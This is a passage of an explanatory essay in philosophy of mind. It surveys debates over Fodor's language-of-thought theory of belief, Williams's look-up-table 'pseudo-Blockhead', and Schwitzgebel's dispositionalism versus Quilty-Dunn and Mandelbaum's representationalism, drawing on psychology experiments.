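Pautz considers whether a condition from psychology would work better. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that evidence against a belief causes people discomfort. In the final trial you see two different colours and feel no discomfort, so perhaps "the colours look the same" isn't in your belief box. Pautz replies that if discomfort is necessary for belief, the condition wrongly excludes beliefs of mentally ill people who don't feel it, and probably the beliefs of simple animals. If discomfort is necessary only when the mind is working properly, the condition no longer excludes the scrambled sentence, which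 results from a fault.

These objections may not apply to every strict condition. Mad beliefs usually show in what people do, as when the person with the delusion takes care of the object. A strict condition could exclude an inner sentence only if an ordinary interpretation of the person explained everything she did and felt at least as well. This condition would allow for the delusion but exclude "this tastes horribly bitter". The belief box would still contain nothing about the taste, so secret losing is the more serious problem for strict versions.

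Pautz concludes that Fodor's theory is mistaken, because any version that includes the basic theory and the inertia of meaning has an implication he rejects. It implies secret scrambling if it puts the scrambled sentences in the boxes, and secret losing if it keeps them out.

### Accepting secret scrambling

A defender could accept that your beliefs change in the final trial. Pautz thinks Fodor would have done so, since Fodor wrote that much of what common sense says about belief and desire must be false. Pautz replies that we just know the beliefs don't change. He compares the case to a beautiful painting, which you can't make ugly by changing its hidden microstructure if everything visible stays the same.

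The comparison helps only if belief is like beauty. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum mention creatures on another planet that look and behave like cats but differ in DNA and evolutionary history. On some accounts of what a cat is, these creatures aren't cats. Someone who thinks belief is a hidden state, which psychologists can investigate as biologists investigate cats, will not be surprised that it can change without any outward sign. As with the hourly switch, noticing nothing is no evidence against this view.

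Accepting the verdict is a particular problem for Fodor, because he presented his theory as a vindication of common sense about belief and desire. He held that such a theory must agree with common sense in core cases, where beliefs and desires cause behaviour. The final trial seems to be one of these. The obvious explanation is that you pressed because you saw that the chips were different and knew that this meant cheese. A defender who accepts secret scrambling must say that this explanation is true of the previous trial but false of the final one, even though the same sight led you to press both times.

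She could avoid this problem by claiming only that inner sentences exist and help to explain behaviour. Pautz's argument doesn't count against that claim. But the claim isn't an account of what it is to believe something, so it is compatible with surface supervenience.

### Letting meanings change

Another option is to give up the inertia of meaning. If the meaning of an inner word depends on its current role in a person's thinking, then the old word for green means red during the ten-second swap. You still believe that the tomato looks red, and your beliefs are neither scrambled nor lost.

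If meaning always follows use, error becomes harder to explain. The person who takes care of an inanimate object may just be using "alive" to mean something else that is true of the object. Fodor rejected theories on which a word's meaning depends on all its connections to other words. He allowed that a long-term change in use can eventually change a word's meaning, but ten seconds is too short for that.

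A defender could compromise by saying that a word changes its meaning at once only if it takes over another word's whole role. The complete swap of red and green meets this condition, but the delusion doesn't, because the person still uses "alive" normally for dogs and trees. In the colour-chip experiment, however, the inner word for "same" can keep its normal role everywhere except with the chips, so the compromise doesn't clearly prevent scrambling there.

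According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor held that the meanings of inner symbols help determine which computational state is which. If so, the pattern of your brain activity alone may not determine whether the final trial contains your old word for "same" or your old word for "different" in a new form. On the second description, your beliefs haven't changed. But a defender needs a reason to prefer that description. The most obvious reason is how you now use the word, and Fodor didn't think that was enough to change a meaning.

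Williams answers Pautz's cases of the twins but doesn't discuss the swap. His revised account still assigns meanings to the inner words of anyone who has them, but he may be able to avoid secret scrambling. An interpretation specifies what you believe at each time, and you come out more rational on one where your inner words for red and green trade meanings for ten seconds. Williams could say that the correct interpretation includes this brief change. He would then have to explain why the correct interpretation doesn't also change a word's meaning whenever somebody has a mad belief, since that would make her come out more rational too.

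### Denying that the swap is possible

A defender could also say that nobody's inner words could be swapped without a change in her experiences or dispositions. Pautz argues that they could. If tomatoes began to look green to you and grass began to look red, this would cause your inner colour words to switch, and he sees no reason why something else couldn't cause the same switch. Inner words are supposed to be physical states of the brain, and a fault can produce a physical state without its usual cause.

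Schwitzgebel considers a more promising account, on which having a sentence in your belief box partly consists in being disposed to say it when asked for your opinion. In the ten-second swap you would say that the tomato looks red, so the inner sentence "that looks green" would not be in your belief box. This prevents scrambling, but you have secretly lost a belief unless some other sentence about the tomato's colour is in the box.

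To exclude secret losing as well, the defender would have to claim that anyone who shared your experiences and dispositions must also have inner sentences with the same meanings as yours. That is hard to believe if the network twin is possible. Pautz adds that a theory with this consequence would be indistinguishable from a surface-level theory. The two theories could still differ on what believing consists in, but the defender would have accepted surface supervenience.

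## A conscious being that runs on a look-up table

Williams challenges surface supervenience with a creature he calls pseudo-Blockhead. It has all of Sally's conscious experiences, does everything she consciously does and accepts every sentence she accepts, but a massive look-up table determines what it experiences and does next. It does no reasoning beneath the surface, whereas you would still be reasoning if two of your inner words traded places, because your inner sentences would combine as they did before.

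Williams thinks that this creature, however rich its experience, is "still as dumb as a toaster" and doesn't share Sally's rich beliefs and desires. If he is right, surface supervenience is false, because it implies that the creature believes everything Sally believes. A single missing belief would be enough to refute it, so Williams doesn't have to show that the creature believes nothing.

Pautz excluded the original Blockhead because it isn't conscious. Pseudo-Blockhead is conscious by stipulation, so if it lacks some of Sally's beliefs, there must be another reason.

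### How the creature could work

Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* describes a version of Blockhead whose machinery is easier to picture. Surgeons remove your brain and connect your body by radio to a computer, which runs a workbook of very many, very long spreadsheets. At each moment the computer receives a code for the state of your eyes, ears and other senses and finds that code in the first column of the open sheet. It then moves your muscles as the second column specifies and opens the sheet listed in the third. Which sheet is open depends on everything that has happened so far, which takes the place of memory. Your body behaves exactly as it would have with your brain in charge.

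To get pseudo-Blockhead, we can imagine a further column that determines what the creature experiences next, including its mental images and silent speech. Williams allows inner sentences, a connectionist network or "dualist magic" to implement the table:

- **Inner sentences.** The creature stores a vast list of sentences like "after history 5,012, produce output 88", and its only rule is to find the one that applies.
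- **A network.** There is one hidden unit for each possible input pattern. The unit has a weight of 1 from every input that is on in its pattern and −1 from every input that is off, and it switches on only if the total equals the number of inputs that are on in the pattern. No other pattern reaches that total. With sixteen inputs, this takes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 hidden units, whereas Network A had four.
- **A soul.** The laws that govern the soul pair each possible history of experience with the next experience and action.

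So you can know that a creature thinks in sentences, runs on a network or has a soul without knowing whether it only looks things up. Williams can therefore agree that some network twins and some brainless twins have beliefs, while denying that all of them share Sally's beliefs.

### From a wet path to rain

Suppose Sally now speaks a language. One morning she opens the door, says to herself "the path is wet" and then "it rained", and goes back for her boots. Underlying what she says to herself, an inner sentence about the path combines with a stored one meaning that rain wets paths, and they produce a third meaning that it rained. The stored sentence is also useful on other mornings and for other paths.

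Pseudo-Blockhead has the same experiences and also goes back for its boots. A few rows of its table might look like this, though in the full table each row would depend on the creature's whole history:

| What it experiences | What comes next |
|---|---|
| wet path, birdsong, "the path is wet" | "it rained"; goes back for boots |
| wet path, no birdsong, "the path is wet" | "it rained"; goes back for boots |
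| wet path, hose running, "the path is wet" | "someone left the hose on"; turns it off |
| dry path, birdsong, "the path is dry" | walks on |

No row contains the information that rain wets paths. The first two rows agree, but nothing connects them, so you could replace "it rained" with "it snowed" in the second row without affecting the first. By contrast, changing Sally's stored sentence about rain would probably change what she concluded on many different mornings.

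### Whether it is a surface duplicate

Pseudo-Blockhead is a counterexample to surface supervenience only if it is Sally's surface duplicate. Pautz counts causal and inferential relations as surface-level facts, and Williams expects him to question whether pseudo-Blockhead shares Sally's. We ordinarily think that one particular belief leads to another, but in pseudo-Blockhead one entire conscious state leads to another through the table.

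Williams says the question can't be settled until someone explains what these surface relations are supposed to be. He imagines a conscious experience E that leads to a conscious action D through a chain of hidden brain states H₁, …, Hₙ, and considers several ways to describe the relation between E and D.

One could require the relation to run through those particular hidden states. Then pseudo-Blockhead wouldn't share Sally's inference, because its table contains nothing like her inner sentence about rain. But Pautz's network twin and brainless twin also lack her hidden states, so they wouldn't be her surface duplicates either. Agents would count as alike on the surface only if the hidden states behind their thoughts and actions were alike too. Surface supervenience would then be much easier to defend, but Fodor could accept it.

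A less demanding requirement is that the hidden states have the same causal structure, whatever they are made of. In Sally, information about the path and information about rain combine to produce a conclusion. Pseudo-Blockhead finds a row in its table and follows it, so it still fails. The network twin fails too, because his network has no matching states at any level, and so does the brainless twin, who has no hidden states. This reading also requires surface duplicates to meet something close to the inner isomorphism constraint, although Pautz's surface was supposed to leave such facts out. Williams concludes that Pautz can't intend either reading.

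At the other extreme, E only has to be somewhere in D's causal history. When pseudo-Blockhead says to itself "it rained", the sentence "the path is wet" is part of that history, because it was part of the state that the table matched. Williams says that on this reading pseudo-Blockhead does duplicate the surface relations. Surface supervenience then implies that it believes everything Sally believes, including that it rained and that rain wets paths.

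But this last reading is too loose to describe an inference. The state that the table matched also included the birdsong, so the birdsong is in the causal history of "it rained", yet nobody would say that the creature concluded that it had rained because a bird was singing. Sally's conclusion may not have depended on the birdsong at all, in which case pseudo-Blockhead has a causal relation that she lacks. It counts as her duplicate only if the reading is so loose that whatever she was hearing at the time is also a cause of her conclusion.

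On a better account, which doesn't mention hidden states, one conscious state leads to another if the second would not have occurred had the first been different and everything else as similar as possible. Sally would still have concluded that it had rained if the bird had been silent, but not if the path had been dry. So her conclusion came from seeing the path rather than hearing the bird. Pseudo-Blockhead has all of Sally's dispositions, so it passes this test whenever she does.

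Each reading so far either counts pseudo-Blockhead as a duplicate or excludes Pautz's own twins along with it. That is a good reason to treat pseudo-Blockhead as a duplicate, at least until a surface theorist finds a reading that includes the twins but excludes pseudo-Blockhead.

### Williams's revised account

Williams can no longer say that pseudo-Blockhead lacks Sally's beliefs because it lacks a separate state for each of them, since he has given up the inner isomorphism constraint. His revised account starts from the idea of a space of possible interpretations of an agent. Each point in the space is a complete interpretation, which specifies what the agent believes and desires at every time. Interpretations can assign contents to different things:

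- A stage-based interpretation pairs the whole agent at a time with her beliefs and desires.
- A state-based interpretation pairs the agent's inner states with attitudes and contents.
- A compositional interpretation pairs the word-like parts of inner states with things such as objects and properties. It also has rules for working out what whole inner sentences mean.

These kinds of interpretation are compatible, because a finer one determines a coarser one. Suppose J is a compositional interpretation of Sally on which one of her inner words stands for tomatoes. J's rules give her inner sentences their contents. If we also know from their functional roles which sentences she believes and which express her desires, we have a state-based interpretation, J*. J* covers only the beliefs she explicitly represents. If her other beliefs are dispositions to represent things explicitly, then J* determines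 a stage-based interpretation, J**, on which Sally might believe at ten o'clock that there is a tomato on the vine. For a creature that thinks with maps, we would start with an interpretation of its maps and reach a stage-based interpretation in a similar way.

For any agent x, Williams then uses Sₓ for the finest-grained space that is relevant to creatures of x's kind. He calls this the space tailored to x. His account consists of two claims, which he takes to be necessary:

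1. x believes that p if and only if x believes that p according to the correct interpretation of x within Sₓ.
2. J is the correct interpretation of x within Sₓ if and only if J makes x more rational than any other interpretation in Sₓ does, given x's evidence and dispositions to act.

A footnote adds that x believes that p according to J if and only if x believes that p according to the stage-based interpretation that J determines.

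This also answers a question from Chalmers, who asked how a theory that interprets whole inner states could be sensitive to their structure. On the revised account, an agent's inner structure determines which kind of interpretation applies to it. If an agent thinks in inner sentences, the theory interprets the words in them. The two claims don't require each belief to have its own inner state.

Like the original Blockhead, pseudo-Blockhead needs a different fine-grained interpretation from Sally's, but this doesn't show that its beliefs differ from hers. Williams withdraws any suggestion that all thinkers must share one fine-grained space, but he describes the stage-based space as common to everyone, and he says in his footnote that the stage-based interpretation settles what an agent believes. Pseudo-Blockhead has the same experiences and dispositions as Sally, so if it also has the same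 evidence, the most rationalizing stage-based interpretation should be the same for both.

The account's implications are clearer if inner sentences implement the table. The tailored space is then presumably compositional, so we need to assign meanings to the inner words that stand for histories and outputs. On any natural assignment, the sentence "after history 5,012, produce output 88" is about which output follows which history, and doesn't mean that it rained. The creature might believe a vast number of such sentences, but it would not have Sally's beliefs about the weather.

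If a network or a soul implements the table, pseudo-Blockhead's beliefs depend on which space is tailored to it. It seems to have all of Sally's beliefs if that space is the stage-based one, but it has none if there is no such space. Williams gives no general rule for deciding which case applies, so he still lacks a reason to treat a lookup-only network differently from one that generalises.

### Accepting that the creature believes

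A surface theorist can say that pseudo-Blockhead believes everything Sally believes. Williams thinks nobody would agree unless they already accepted surface supervenience. That seems too strong. On Schwitzgebel's view, for example, a creature with all of Sally's dispositions has all her beliefs.

It also helps to imagine being pseudo-Blockhead. When asked for 17 times 24, it thinks "17 times 20 is 340", then "17 times 4 is 68", then "that makes 408". It may feel uncertain halfway through and check. Neither a toaster nor the original Blockhead does any of this. If you think of pseudo-Blockhead as a robot with some experiences added, you are likely to underestimate how much of an ordinary mental life it has.

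Williams could reply that this sequence only looks like reasoning. Each step occurs because a row of the table lists it, and the creature has no general ability to multiply that it uses on other numbers. This reply is somewhat persuasive, but it supports his case better for some beliefs than for others. The creature most plausibly lacks general beliefs, such as the belief that rain wets paths, because Sally has one stored sentence that she uses on many occasions and the creature has only unconnected rows. It is harder to deny that the creature believes there is a tomato in front of it while it looks at one and reaches for it.

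Pautz has a further reason to credit the being with the tomato belief, since he holds that experiences by their nature give reasons for belief. Williams disagrees, because he thinks an experience gives someone a reason to believe something only as part of a well-functioning cognitive system, in which the relevant part has the purpose of producing true beliefs. He applies this to a duplicate of Sally that forms by chance in a world with no other living things. Nothing in her has any purpose, so in his view her experience of a tomato gives her no reason to believe anything round is there.

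He could say something similar about pseudo-Blockhead if its table had no purpose, but a table could have one. Somebody might have built it to keep the creature's view of the world accurate, or the creature's species might have inherited it because it served their ancestors well. And a neural network could come together by chance and have no purpose. Whether a creature's inner workings have a purpose therefore depends on their history, not on whether the creature reasons or looks things up.

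Pelczar would also say that the creature has beliefs, but for a different reason. He defends a version of input-output functionalism, the view that systems with the same input-output properties have the same mental properties, whatever happens between input and output. These properties concern how the states of a brain's motor neurons, or their artificial equivalents, depend on the earlier states of its sensory neurons. If you believe that voles are mammals, then on his view so does a robot whose artificial brain has the same input-output properties as yours, and so does a body that runs on his spreadsheets.

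Pelczar's view is not quite surface supervenience. A brain's sensory neurons are hidden from its owner, and Pelczar identifies beliefs and other cognitive properties with properties of brains, natural or artificial, so he would presumably deny that Pautz's brainless twin has any such properties. Still, his view shows that one can reject Williams's verdict without starting from claims about conscious experience.

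### Adding to the surface

Alternatively, a surface theorist could agree that pseudo-Blockhead lacks Sally's beliefs and say that it differs from her on the surface. Pautz's own theory already requires the right causal and inferential connections to conscious experience. In his review of Williams's book, he mentions that one could add a "causality condition" to exclude the original Blockhead. He credits the idea to the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, and notes that J. O'Rourke has raised a problem for it.

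A condition suited to this case might require that Sally's acceptance of "the path is wet" itself cause her to accept "it rained". One could argue that in pseudo-Blockhead the cause is instead the whole conscious state, including the birdsong. The brainless twin meets the condition, because in him one acceptance directly causes another. This condition is stricter than the test of what would have happened if the path had been dry, but it doesn't require any particular hidden states.

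It is less clear whether the network twin meets it. His network also takes in the path and the birdsong together and processes them through many of the same links. We could say that the path is the cause because some of the network's weights respond to wet paths in the same way whatever the birds are doing, but that would rely on a fact about the inside of the network. Pelczar cites Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's discussion as an example of the view that a brain's internal wiring matters.

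A surface theorist might not mind this. Perhaps hidden facts determine which conscious states cause which, and these causal facts determine what someone believes. Surface supervenience would then be true, because any hidden difference that affected belief would also make a difference on the surface. But neither the agent nor anyone watching could detect that difference, because Pseudo-Blockhead feels just as Sally does when she draws a conclusion, and it then does the same things.

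That is awkward for Pautz, who argued against Fodor that a person's beliefs can't change in secret. Suppose a look-up table takes over from Sally's brain at noon for ten minutes. If she has no beliefs during that time, she secretly loses them and then gets them back. Pautz also accepts what he calls the conscious-life constraint, which says that a conscious individual's beliefs and desires can't radically change unless her experiences or her dispositions to act consciously change. Sally's experiences and dispositions don't change at noon, so the constraint implies that she keeps most of her beliefs while the table is in control. Accepting that pseudo-Blockhead has beliefs would therefore fit the rest of Pautz's view much better than adding to the surface.

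### Denying the experiences

One could also say that nothing that runs on a look-up table could have Sally's experiences. If so, pseudo-Blockhead is impossible and therefore not a counterexample to surface supervenience. Williams can't easily prove that it is possible, since he admits that he has no theory of conscious experience.

Some theories of experience support the denial. Pautz describes and rejects one theory on which being conscious of red consists in having a brain state that has the function of tracking red things and is poised to influence the cognitive system. On this theory, a creature that has only a table has no experiences if a table isn't a cognitive system. Pelczar reports that most functionalists today hold a related view, that having a mind depends on the detailed processing throughout the brain. They would deny, or at least doubt, that a body run by spreadsheets had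 a mind.

But as Pelczar formulates it, this view is only about what the laws of nature allow. Surface supervenience also covers agents that our laws rule out, so defending it requires the stronger claim that no laws could allow experience without the right processing.

Pelczar thinks our laws would make the spreadsheet creature conscious. He argues for this with a version of Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument, which concerns whether your experiences could change back and forth without your noticing as you switched between two mechanisms. If he is right, anyone who built the spreadsheets and connected them to a body would make something very like pseudo-Blockhead.

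The table could also replace only part of Sally's brain. Suppose that the parts that produce her visual experiences and the sound of her silent speech stay in place, and a table replaces only the processing that leads from one to the other. Someone who identifies her experiences with activity in the remaining parts has no reason to think that the experiences would disappear. Someone who thinks that an experience is conscious only because reasoning systems can use it could more plausibly say that they would.

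Pautz cannot easily deny that pseudo-Blockhead has experiences, because his brainless twin has all of yours with no underlying mechanism. If experiences can occur without any mechanism, it is hard to see why a look-up table would prevent them. A surface theorist who wants to rule out pseudo-Blockhead by denying its experiences should therefore give up the brainless twin too, and base the case against the inner isomorphism constraint on the network twin alone.

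## A person whose words and conduct disagree

Sally, her twins and pseudo-Blockhead all behave as you would expect from their experiences and from what they say to themselves, but real people often don't. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, describes a man who sincerely says that women and men are intellectually equal and would defend this passionately in a debate. But he feels surprised when a woman makes an intelligent comment at a meeting, and it takes more evidence to convince him that a woman is smart than that a man is.

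Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right to say either that this man believes women and men are equally intelligent or that he doesn't. He calls this an in-between case of belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum instead favour the view that people in such cases have two contradictory beliefs. On this view, the man's mind stores one representation with the content that women and men are equally intelligent (P) and another with the content that they are not (not-P), and each drives some of his behaviour. A representation here is an inner item with a content, such as an inner sentence in Fodor's theory.

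Other philosophers would say he has only one of the beliefs at a time. According to Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, he believes only P on the views of Tamar Gendler and Aaron Zimmerman, because belief is what guides our thoughtful responses to evidence. Gendler calls the automatic reactions that go against it "aliefs". On David Hunter's view he believes only not-P, and on Darrell Rowbottom's he shifts between the two. Schwitzgebel replies with the similar case of Juliet, a professor who argues well and sincerely for racial equality, though black students never seem bright to her. We can praise her for how she assesses the research, but not for having deeply egalitarian convictions. She warrants some of the reactions we reserve for people who believe P and some of those we reserve for people who believe not-P.

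### Liberal dispositionalism

Schwitzgebel's diagnosis follows from his general account of belief. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000) begins with dispositional stereotypes, the clusters of dispositions that people associate with a trait or a belief. The stereotype for being hot-tempered, for example, includes getting angry at minor provocations and taking a long time to cool off.

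The stereotype for the belief that there is beer in the fridge includes three kinds of disposition. Some are behavioural, such as being ready to offer a thirsty guest a beer. Others are phenomenal, or dispositions to have certain conscious experiences, such as surprise at opening the fridge and finding no beer. The rest are cognitive, or dispositions to enter other mental states, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. If those other states were hidden, the account would no longer concern only behaviour and experience. Schwitzgebel therefore treats the terms for them as placeholders, which one could in principle define all together by their links to behaviour and experience.

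On this account, believing something means matching the stereotype for that belief closely enough and in the right respects. Nobody could list every disposition in a stereotype, and no single one is necessary or sufficient for the belief. How closely a person must match the stereotype depends on the context.

The dispositions hold only if all else is equal. Joe may believe there is beer in his fridge but not offer his guest any because he is stingy, or not mention it because a gunman has told him to keep quiet. Neither failure counts against his having the belief. But if we could excuse every failure this way, we could ascribe any belief to anyone. Schwitzgebel doubts that an explicit rule can separate good excuses from bad ones, but he suggests asking how widespread the failure is. Joe would say there was beer in the fridge as soon as the gunman left. The man at the meeting has no such excuse,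 because nothing outside him produces his surprise, and he reacts similarly whenever he has to judge how clever a woman is.

Schwitzgebel describes personality traits in the same way. In his example, Villia is scrupulously honest except about her dating life. If someone asks whether she is honest, the careful answer is to say where she is and where she isn't. A simple answer may still be enough for a particular purpose. "He believes they're equal" is enough for someone who wants to know which side the man will take in a debate, but a woman deciding whether to work for him would find "he doesn't really believe it" more useful.

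An in-between belief is different from a lack of confidence, since the man may feel completely sure that women and men are equal. Forgetting can also involve in-between belief. In college, Schwitzgebel could easily recall the last name of his roommate's best friend. Later he could only pick it out from similar names, and eventually he forgot it altogether. He sees no precise moment when the belief disappeared.

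### Two beliefs in separate stores

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that people keep their beliefs in separate fragments, which can contradict each other. They borrow an example from Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the railroad ran roughly north–south and that the two were more or less parallel. He could hold all three beliefs because he did not bring them together. Similarly, the man could use an egalitarian fragment when he plans and speaks, and a sexist one when he reacts without thinking.

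Representationalists can explain forgetting without partly stored beliefs, because access to a stored representation comes in degrees. More or fewer of a person's mental systems may be able to use it, and they may find it more or less easily. Schwitzgebel's memory could have contained the name throughout the years when he could recognise it but not recall it. Schwitzgebel grants that the yes-or-no picture comes from metaphors like the belief box and isn't essential to representational theories. In-between cases therefore don't refute these theories, though his own theory accommodates them more easily.

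Schwitzgebel rejects the diagnosis of two beliefs. He argues that nobody can have the whole pattern of dispositions for believing P and the whole pattern for believing not-P, just as nobody can be both a thorough extravert and a thorough introvert. To make sense of the claim that the man believes both, you have to add that he acts like an egalitarian in some respects and like a sexist in others. That already describes his dispositions, and Schwitzgebel thinks that calling them two beliefs adds nothing. The man might still have two contradictory representations, but Schwitzgebel holds that "representation is not belief".

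Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that it adds information about how his mind works. They use another of Schwitzgebel's examples, a mother who sincerely denies that her teenage son smokes marijuana but is suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes. She also loudly condemns a friend whose child smokes it. They say the topic activates both of her conflicting beliefs, and she relieves the resulting discomfort by judging her friend harshly. But they also say that people relieve such discomfort in whatever way comes easily, so they could also have explained her behaviour if she had been unusually forgiving toward her friend.

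### The alien and schmelief

Schwitzgebel asks us to imagine an alien whose inner workings are as different from ours as they can be. It sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees on our internet and recoils in horror. It would never buy a pair except as a joke, and it thinks less of anyone who wears them. Its feelings and inferences also match those of a person who finds plaid dungarees hideous. Schwitzgebel suggests that most of us would naturally say it believes they are hideous. He also imagines a creature built just like us that has none of these dispositions, and thinks we would say it lacks the belief.

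Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum don't accept such intuitions as a guide. They expect that ordinary judgments about who believes what will often be wrong, because people acquire and use representations unconsciously.

Another of Schwitzgebel's arguments relies less on intuition. Suppose we decided that the alien doesn't have beliefs and invented the word "schmelief" for what it has instead. Your friend Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and your friend Jordan, who is built like the alien, schmelieves it. You would soon want a third word for what they have in common, because that is what matters when you choose their birthday presents. You would also use it for new acquaintances whose inner workings you didn't know. Schwitzgebel's word for this is "lululieve", and he argues that it would be the most useful of the three. He concludes that it is what we meant, or should have meant, by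 "believe" all along.

A psychologist would not need to tell Trina and Jordan apart to predict how each will change her mind, because by stipulation they have the same dispositions, including how they would respond to arguments. The psychologist would need the distinction only to predict something like the effect of brain surgery. So the argument is a strong case for having a word that ignores inner workings. It is weaker evidence that "believe" is that word, since we might not have a word for everything it would be useful to have one for.

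### Cynthia's beers

Schwitzgebel also argues that representational theories raise questions that have no real answers. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), he criticises a strong version of these theories, which he associates with Fodor and Mandelbaum. On this version, someone who believes that P normally has a representation with exactly that content, the representation is either present or absent, and people act and reason by retrieving specific representations like it.

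Cynthia believes that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the door of her fridge. She also seems to believe that there are fewer than five, that there is cheap beer in the kitchen, and so on. If nine features of such a belief, like the place, price and brand, could each take ten values, there would be 10⁹ combinations. Storing just one per cent of them would take ten million representations. Representationalists therefore distinguish core beliefs, which Cynthia stores, from tacit beliefs, which she can quickly derive from them.

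Schwitzgebel has two main objections to this. One is that people can quickly derive things they don't already believe. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is, and 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, so 112 is not divisible by 3. Anyone who knows the rule can work this out in a moment, but most people who know it didn't already believe that 112 is not divisible by 3. He adds that if someone's stored beliefs contain a contradiction, every proposition follows from them. That point has less force against Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who hold that contradictory beliefs are stored in different fragments.

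The other objection is that we have no way to tell which of Cynthia's beliefs are the core ones. She might store "there's beer in the fridge" and derive the sentence about Lucky Lager, or the reverse, or store both, or derive both from something else. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think experiments could settle questions like this, because retrieving a stored belief should take less time than inferring a new one. If you have stored the belief that there are eight planets, you should agree to that faster than to "there are fewer than 127 planets". They admit this holds only if other things are equal, since retrieving an old password can take longer than making an easy inference. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could separate these differences from differences in how long the sentences take to understand.

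Pautz takes the inner isomorphism constraint to cover only core beliefs. The difficulty of testing for core beliefs is therefore a problem for the constraint, because without a way to tell which beliefs are core, nobody can say which ones need a separate inner state. The difficulty doesn't show that there are no core beliefs.

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, calls a related puzzle the Problem of Causal Specification. When Cynthia gets up to fetch a beer, is it because of a representation about beer, about Lucky Lager, or about bottles in the fridge door? It seemed reasonable to ask whether Inspector Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel or his belief about the train, which are quite different. But Cynthia's beliefs overlap so much that asking which one she relied on seems empty.

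Representationalists can say that Cynthia stores her beliefs in some form other than a list of sentences. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argues against Schwitzgebel's account and emphasises that people store beliefs in several formats. For example, a single map-like representation of the kitchen could hold a great many of Cynthia's beliefs. She would then need fewer representations, but the map would violate the constraint, as Lewis's map of Collingwood and Fitzroy does.

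### Explaining what people do

The main argument for stored representations is that they explain behaviour. Suppose you ask Alyssa for the capital of California and she answers "Chicago". A dispositionalist can say that she believes Chicago is the capital and that people with this belief tend to answer that way. But giving such answers is part of what the belief consists in, so the dispositionalist has said little more than that Alyssa tends to do what she just did. A representationalist can say that she had stored a sentence naming Chicago as the capital, and that your question made her retrieve it. Schwitzgebel (2020) himself gives this example in *Superficialism about Belief* and grants that the representationalist explanation would be better if it were correct.

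Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add that a disposition can't cause anything by itself. A fragile glass breaks only when something hits it, and they think a belief likewise affects behaviour only through an event such as the activation of a representation. If the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition, the obvious psychological candidate is a representation, and they see no prospect of matching each belief to a kind of brain state instead. Denying that beliefs are causes wouldn't account for inference, in which believing the premises causes you to believe the conclusion.

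Schwitzgebel points out that "because" doesn't always introduce a cause of this kind, as when we say that a glass broke because it was fragile. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum agree that such explanations can be useful, but they also want to know the mechanism. A dispositionalist can want to know the mechanism too, since she can accept that representations produce Alyssa's dispositions.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum support their argument with experiments. In one from 1956, Jerome Bruner and colleagues asked some people to make a pile of the spades and clubs in a pack of cards, and others to make a pile of the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts. Both groups had to pick out the same 26 cards, but the first group was much faster and made fewer mistakes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain this by the form of each group's belief about its task. Someone in the second group recognises a spade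 and then has to translate "spade" into "not a diamond and not a heart". A dispositionalist can list the differences in speed and silent speech among the two groups' dispositions, but can't explain them without saying something about inner states.

In another experiment, published by Reverberi and colleagues in 2012, participants read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". When a 3 then appeared too briefly for them to notice, they responded faster to an 8, but an unnoticed 8 did not speed up their response to a 3. A mere association between the two numbers would probably work in both directions, so the result suggests that unconscious inference is sensitive to the form of a sentence. Both experiments are good evidence that people use structured representations. But they tested instructions and sentences that the participants had just been given, which may work differently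 from beliefs held for years.

The best-known experiment is about how beliefs change. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do boring tasks such as turning knobs, then asked some of them to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. They paid 20 students $1 for this lie and another 20 students $20. Afterwards the students rated how enjoyable the tasks had been on a scale from −5 to 5. The average was 1.35 in the $1 group, −0.05 in the $20 group and −0.45 among students who had not lied.

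Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. Twenty dollars was a lot of money in 1959, so the students who were paid that much had an excuse for lying. Those who lied for $1 had no excuse, so their lie conflicted with their belief that they were good people. They unconsciously resolved the conflict by coming to believe that the tasks had been fun, in which case they hadn't lied. This explanation treats beliefs as particular states that conflict with and change one another.

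Later evidence is mixed. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm*, tested 4,898 people at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They used a version of the experiment from the 1980s, in which participants write an essay against their own opinion, here in favour of higher tuition fees. Some participants could choose whether to write it, while others had to. Having no choice gives people an excuse, as the $20 did, so dissonance theory predicts a larger change of attitude in those who chose freely, as Sleegers (2024) explains in *When Replication Fails*. The essay writers did change their attitudes, but those with a choice changed no more than the others, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*.

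This result counts against the explanation more than against the claim that attitudes change. People who have to think of reasons for higher fees may simply find some of them convincing. The replication didn't repeat the comparison between $1 and $20, so the result of that comparison may still hold, but it comes from two groups of 20 students.

Since 2014, Mandelbaum and others have also argued that people automatically believe whatever they take in and can reject it only afterwards. They call this the Spinozan view, and *The Science of Belief* (Porot and Mandelbaum, 2022) defends it. *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical* describes some of the evidence, from experiments by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues in the early 1990s. Participants read a fictional police report that labelled some details as false. When a second task distracted them, they recommended shorter prison sentences if the false details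 favoured the criminal and longer ones if the false details were incriminating.

On Mandelbaum's version of the view, if someone tells you that dogs are made of paper, you believe it even after you reject it as absurd. Schwitzgebel finds this hard to accept. The prison sentences don't clearly support it either, because busy readers may have forgotten which details the labels marked as false. Someone who forgets the label will treat a detail in a police report as true. That would show she stored the detail, but not that she believed it while she knew it was false.

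### Planets before Newton

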